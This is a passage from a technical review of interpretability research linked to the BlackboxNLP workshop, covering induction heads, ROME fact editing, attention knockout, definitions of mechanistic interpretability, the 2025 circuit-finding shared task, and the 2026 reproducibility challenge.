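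Amini and Kosseim explain the gap with the sentence "football is life", which a model has to classify as being about sport or fruit. An LSTM can move the information from "football" into the vector for "is" and attend to that instead. This fits the earlier finding that attention is a better guide when the encoder doesn't mix words. But an imitator that works this way is a different network, and its attention to "is" may accurately reflect how it works. The score counts against the first model only if two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, a doubtful assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified behind many tests of faithfulness. The score also covers only models with a single attention mechanism, so it doesn't apply directly to Transformers.

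Two other papers dealt with explanations in ordinary language. At the 2021 edition, Prasad and colleagues presented *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* According to Neely and colleagues, the paper defined three measures of how well human-written explanations match the words that integrated gradients picks out, and found the closest match for BERT. That result depends on integrated gradients accurately reflecting what the model did. In the shortcut test, its precision on BERT ranged from 0.10 to 0.99 depending on the data and settings, so an apparent mismatch between person and model might come from the method.

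*Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) examined models that write out reasons for their answers, on tasks including commonsense questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The explanations that people rated highly were not necessarily the ones that helped most with the task. This is a practical reason not to choose explanation methods by asking people which results they like. A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either, because it can help someone reach the right answer without giving the reason the model used.

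A more direct check is to ask people to predict what the model will do next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) did this with large language models that explain their own answers. Participants predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question and described how they did so. The explanations helped most when they stated a clear criterion that also applied to the follow-up. They helped little when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't addressed, and persuasive explanations sometimes distracted people from better clues.

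## Mechanistic methods and the workshop's shared tasks

Saliency scores can show which words mattered to a prediction, but not how the network used them. Two of the three keynotes at the 2022 workshop were about what happens inside the network. Catherine Olsson, a research engineer at Anthropic, talked about a small mechanism that lets a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. David Bau of Northeastern University talked about finding a fact inside a model and changing it.

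### Induction heads

A Transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions and consists of several **attention heads**, each with its own attention weights. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately.

Suppose a review mentions the "Hotel Brindlemere", an invented name, and the word "Hotel" comes up again later. A good guess for the next word is "Brindlemere". More generally, after the sequence A B … A, the guess is B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers produce it:

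1. At every position, the first head copies in information about the previous token. The representation of "Brindlemere" now records that "Hotel" came just before it.
2. At the second "Hotel", the second head searches for positions that follow an earlier "Hotel". It finds "Brindlemere", puts a large attention weight on it and makes it more probable as the next word.

The second head is the **induction head**. The rule works for any A and B, so the researchers could identify these heads by giving models repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases could not help.

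They also proposed, more broadly, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it by subtracting the average loss (prediction error) at the 50th token from the average loss at the 500th. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6, the score is −0.4.

The researchers studied 34 Transformers during training. In all those with more than one layer, in-context learning improved sharply early on, just as induction heads formed. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads could form shifted the improvement too. In small models, the researchers also switched the heads off, and in-context learning fell greatly. Olsson's abstract in the BlackboxNLP proceedings distinguishes this causal evidence in small models from the correlational evidence in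 larger ones. The paper grades it as follows:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The weakness in the last column is that something else may have developed at the same moment as the heads. Later researchers did switch off induction heads in somewhat larger models, in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025). Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then fell to chance on a task with artificial sequences, and a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good causal evidence for that task,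 but it doesn't establish that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in ordinary text.

### Tracing and editing facts

Bau's main example from language was ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that he, Kevin Meng, Alex Andonian and the workshop organiser Yonatan Belinkov had introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It begins with **causal tracing**, which looks for the representations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. For the prompt "Emmanuel Macron is the President of", the steps are:

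1. Run the model normally and save all its representations. Suppose it gives "France" a probability of 0.80.
2. Disturb the vectors for "Emmanuel Macron" and run it again. The probability of "France" drops to, say, 0.05.
3. Repeat the disturbed run, but put back one saved representation. If the probability recovers to 0.45, that representation has an effect of 0.40.

Repeating the third step for every position and layer gives a map of effects. In GPT models, the largest effects came from MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

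ROME then changes one matrix *W* in such an MLP. It treats the matrix as a memory that turns a key *k*, here the vector for Macron, into a value *v*, which leads to "France". To make the model answer "England" instead, it calculates a new value *v\** and adds a matrix Δ so that

*(W + Δ)k ≈ v\**

as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes it. The simplest suitable matrix is

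*Δ = (v\* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)*

This gives exactly *v\** for the key *k* and changes nothing for a key at right angles to it. Real keys overlap, so an edit can affect other facts. ROME uses a refined version of the formula to limit this effect.

A good edit has to carry over to rephrased prompts and leave other facts unchanged. Bau's abstract describes a trade-off between these two goals, but ROME did well on both. Ordinary retraining can do badly on the second. When it was used on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it inserted the new fact every time, but the retrained model answered nearly 90% of the test prompts about neighbouring subjects incorrectly.

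Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, much as causal tracing had suggested, and took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues cast doubt on that inference by showing that editing weights in other places could also change a fact. A successful edit therefore does not necessarily show where the model originally stored the fact.

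### How a model retrieves a fact

Hase's result motivated Bastings's work in this area. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a model retrieves a fact, whereas earlier work had mostly studied where the fact was stored. Their co-authors were Katja Filippova, who had written the 2020 paper on attention with Bastings, and Amir Globerson. In one of their examples, the model should complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, and "is owned by" expresses the relation.

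Their main method, **attention knockout**, prevents one position from drawing on information from another. Before the model calculates its attention weights, they set the relevant scores to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights zero. They did this in several neighbouring layers at once, nine of the 48 in GPT-2 and five of the 28 in GPT-J, to reduce the chance that information had already passed between the positions in an earlier layer. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it had completed correctly.

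Blocking the last position's access to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking access to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect came in earlier layers. From these and further experiments, the researchers concluded that the models retrieve a fact in three steps:

1. **The model builds up the subject.** Early MLPs add many related facts to the representation of the subject's last token. The researchers translated this representation into words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words were related to the subject, by a measure based on Wikipedia. Switching off early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.
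2. **The relation reaches the last position.** In the example, "is owned by" determines which fact about Beats Music the model needs.
3. **Attention heads extract the answer.** In GPT-2, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position ranked the answer first for 68.2% of the prompts. The figure for MLPs was 31.3%. When the researchers blocked access to the subject, the figure for attention fell to 30.2%.

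The answers that the attention heads extracted had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so the heads did more than copy its most prominent word. Some heads also seem to store facts. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. They read these weights as words using a technique that Guy Dar, Geva and colleagues had presented as a poster at the 2022 workshop.

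This work is compatible with Bastings and Filippova's argument against using attention weights as explanations, because its evidence comes from blocking attention and measuring the result rather than from assuming that words with large weights are important.

The account is incomplete because attention did not visibly extract the answer for almost a third of the prompts in GPT-2. Translating a representation into words is only approximate, especially in early layers, and information could still have moved between positions below the blocked layers. The first step may also differ in other models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recall at the last subject token in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

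### What counts as "mechanistic"

Whether all this work counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on the definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who organised the 2022 workshop with Bastings and others, set out four:

- **Narrow technical:** research that explains a network through the causal mechanisms inside it.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights and representations.
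- **Narrow cultural:** any research by the community that calls itself mechanistic.
- **Broad cultural:** all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Attention knockout meets the first of the two technical definitions because it changes the computation and measures the effect. Ordinary probing meets only the second. Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output, and by that standard an induction head is only part of an explanation.

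The cultural definitions exist because two communities grew up separately. NLP researchers had been analysing language models since about 2016 and published mainly at ACL conferences and at BlackboxNLP. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods. Olah's group moved to Anthropic and began studying language models in 2021. Many people joined the second community because they thought that advanced AI might threaten human survival and that understanding it could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, where many NLP researchers never saw it.

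When the two groups met, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods. Activation patching, which replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another, is a good example. In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, attributed the technique to the ROME paper. He classed the technique as mechanistic but did not class ROME that way. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the use of activation patching on neural networks to two papers from 2020. Atticus Geiger and colleagues presented one of them at BlackboxNLP that year, well before the workshop used the label "mechanistic".

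According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. The work on induction heads supports that reply. Earlier researchers had described single attention heads with predictable behaviour, and Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the induction-head work went further by explaining how pairs of heads interact. Olsson and colleagues also report that their group had earlier explained almost completely how very small attention-only models work. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the mechanistic approach "crucial and novel" in computer vision, where saliency methods dominated. The charge of reinvention is therefore more convincing for tools such as probing and patching than for explanations of a whole algorithm.

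The workshop invited Olsson in 2022, and in 2023 it tried to bring the groups together by inviting mechanistic researchers to a panel discussion. Nanda conceded there that mechanistic researchers had begun to engage with general machine learning conferences but not with the specialised NLP venues. An ACL rule on preprints, since changed, had discouraged some of them. But in 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that ACL and BlackboxNLP had struggled to attract this community.

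### The shared tasks

A shared task is another way to settle arguments about methods, because everyone works on the same problem. BlackboxNLP first tried this in 2020, when its *Revealing the content of the neural black box* announced a "shared interpretation mission", which led to one paper in the proceedings. The workshop announced no shared task in its calls and prefaces for 2021 and 2022.

The 2025 task used the benchmark from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe et al., 2025), published that spring. It had two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding causal variables.

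In the first track, a **circuit** is a set of components, such as attention heads and MLPs, and of connections between them. To test one, the organisers replaced everything outside the circuit with the values it would have for an altered input. They then measured *m*, the strength of the model's preference for the correct answer over the answer to the altered input. With *C* for the circuit, *N* for the full network and ∅ for an empty circuit, the circuit's **faithfulness** is

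*f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))*

Take "The rooms in this hotel" as the input and "The room in this hotel" as the altered one, so that *m* measures the preference for "are" over "is". Suppose the full model scores 4. With an empty circuit, every component has its value from the altered sentence, and the score is −4. If a circuit scores 2, its faithfulness is

*(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75*

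A circuit can also score above 1. If it leaves out components that work against "are", *m* might rise to 5, giving a score of 9/8, or 1.125. Whether this is good depends on the purpose, so the task had two measures, both calculated from circuits of nine sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and rewards circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and penalises any difference from the full model, even when the circuit does better.

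Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. The table gives results for one task, in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name. For example, if Mary and John visited a shop and John handed an apple to someone, the missing name is "Mary". Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report these results in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, using test data that they kept private. The baseline estimates the importance of each connection with integrated gradients.

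| Method | CPR, GPT-2 (higher is better) | CPR, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (EAP-IG-inputs) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Improved edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Isolating path effects | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

The hybrid ensemble averaged the scores of four methods and had the best CPR on both models. On GPT-2, its gain over the best existing method was small because another baseline had already reached 2.30. Improved edge selection removed connections whose effect was positive in some data samples and negative in others. It had the better CMD, but the baseline's CMD was already close to zero. Two members of the edge-selection team, Arad and Belinkov, also helped organise the task.

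Isolating path effects follows whole paths through the network instead of single connections. It did well on GPT-2 but far worse than the baseline on Qwen-2.5, where a random circuit had a CMD of 0.72. The Qwen-2.5 result is a clear exception to Arad and colleagues' statement that all the submissions matched or beat even the strongest baselines. The method's success varied by model, as did that of the saliency methods in Bastings's shortcut test.

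The second track tested whether methods could find the part of a model's representation that holds a variable, such as the continent a city is on. For the prompt "Paris is on the continent of", the test replaces that part with its value from a prompt about, say, Tokyo, and checks whether the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia". The strongest baseline was distributed alignment search, which learns which directions in a representation correspond to a variable. One team entered two extensions of it. On Llama-3.1, the simpler one raised the average success rate from 75% to 84% for continents and from 58% to 70% for countries. It did no better than the baseline at finding where the model represents the carried one in addition problems, scoring 53% against 54%.

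Some of these gains may not reflect what is in the model. Both methods add non-linear steps during training, and Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find variables that the model doesn't have. They compare this to the way probes can memorise, and ask for more controls. So a test based on interventions can still have one of the main problems of probing.

Only four teams took part across the two tracks, and many combinations of method and model have no result. Still, BlackboxNLP (2025) included a roundtable on the task and listed mechanistic interpretability first among its topics.

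### The reproducibility challenge of 2026

In 2026 BlackboxNLP invited researchers to recheck published results through its Reproducibility Challenge. It asked them to pick a paper and do at least one of these: strengthen the baselines, find out which parts of the method matter, try it on other models or tasks, or evaluate it differently. It welcomed negative results. The organisers said such work is valuable but often too narrow to find a venue.

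They also gave the same reason as the call for papers, that popular methods can seem to explain untrained networks. Maxime Méloux and colleagues collected much of the evidence for this in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent responses to the people's emotions, because the researchers deliberately ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

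Méloux and colleagues did something similar with BERT. They gave it random weights, ran it on 300 film review sentences and looked for signs of sentiment. Some features of its representations correlated with the positive and negative labels, and a simple probe predicted the labels better than chance. They acknowledge that a standard correction would remove the correlations. The more serious cases are effects that look large compared with chance but not with a random network. If a probe gets 80% on a trained model and 70% on a random one, the 80% should be compared with the 70%, even if guessing would give 50%.

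Most of the paper's other evidence comes from earlier studies. Saliency maps can still look plausible after researchers randomise a model's weights. Sparse autoencoders, which break representations down into features meant to be easier to interpret, find apparently meaningful features in random Transformers. Some methods for finding circuits and causal variables have also produced explanations of random networks, so the problem extends beyond probing and saliency.

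The simplest remedy is to run the same analysis on networks with random weights. If the trained network does better than all *B* random ones, the p-value (the probability of such a result if the trained network were no different) is 1/(*B* + 1), the smallest possible. With 20 random networks this is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Méloux and colleagues found that, for probing, such a test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

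Méloux and colleagues think a harder problem would remain, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. For example, a network may have two separate routes to "are", each sufficient alone. Switching off one might change nothing, and two different circuits could both score close to 1 for faithfulness. Researchers can't always choose the simplest explanation, because sometimes several are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit and using more targeted interventions to narrow them down. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

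Submissions to the challenge closed at the end of July 2026, and the workshop's date was 28 October. As of early December, the challenge appears to have no published results.
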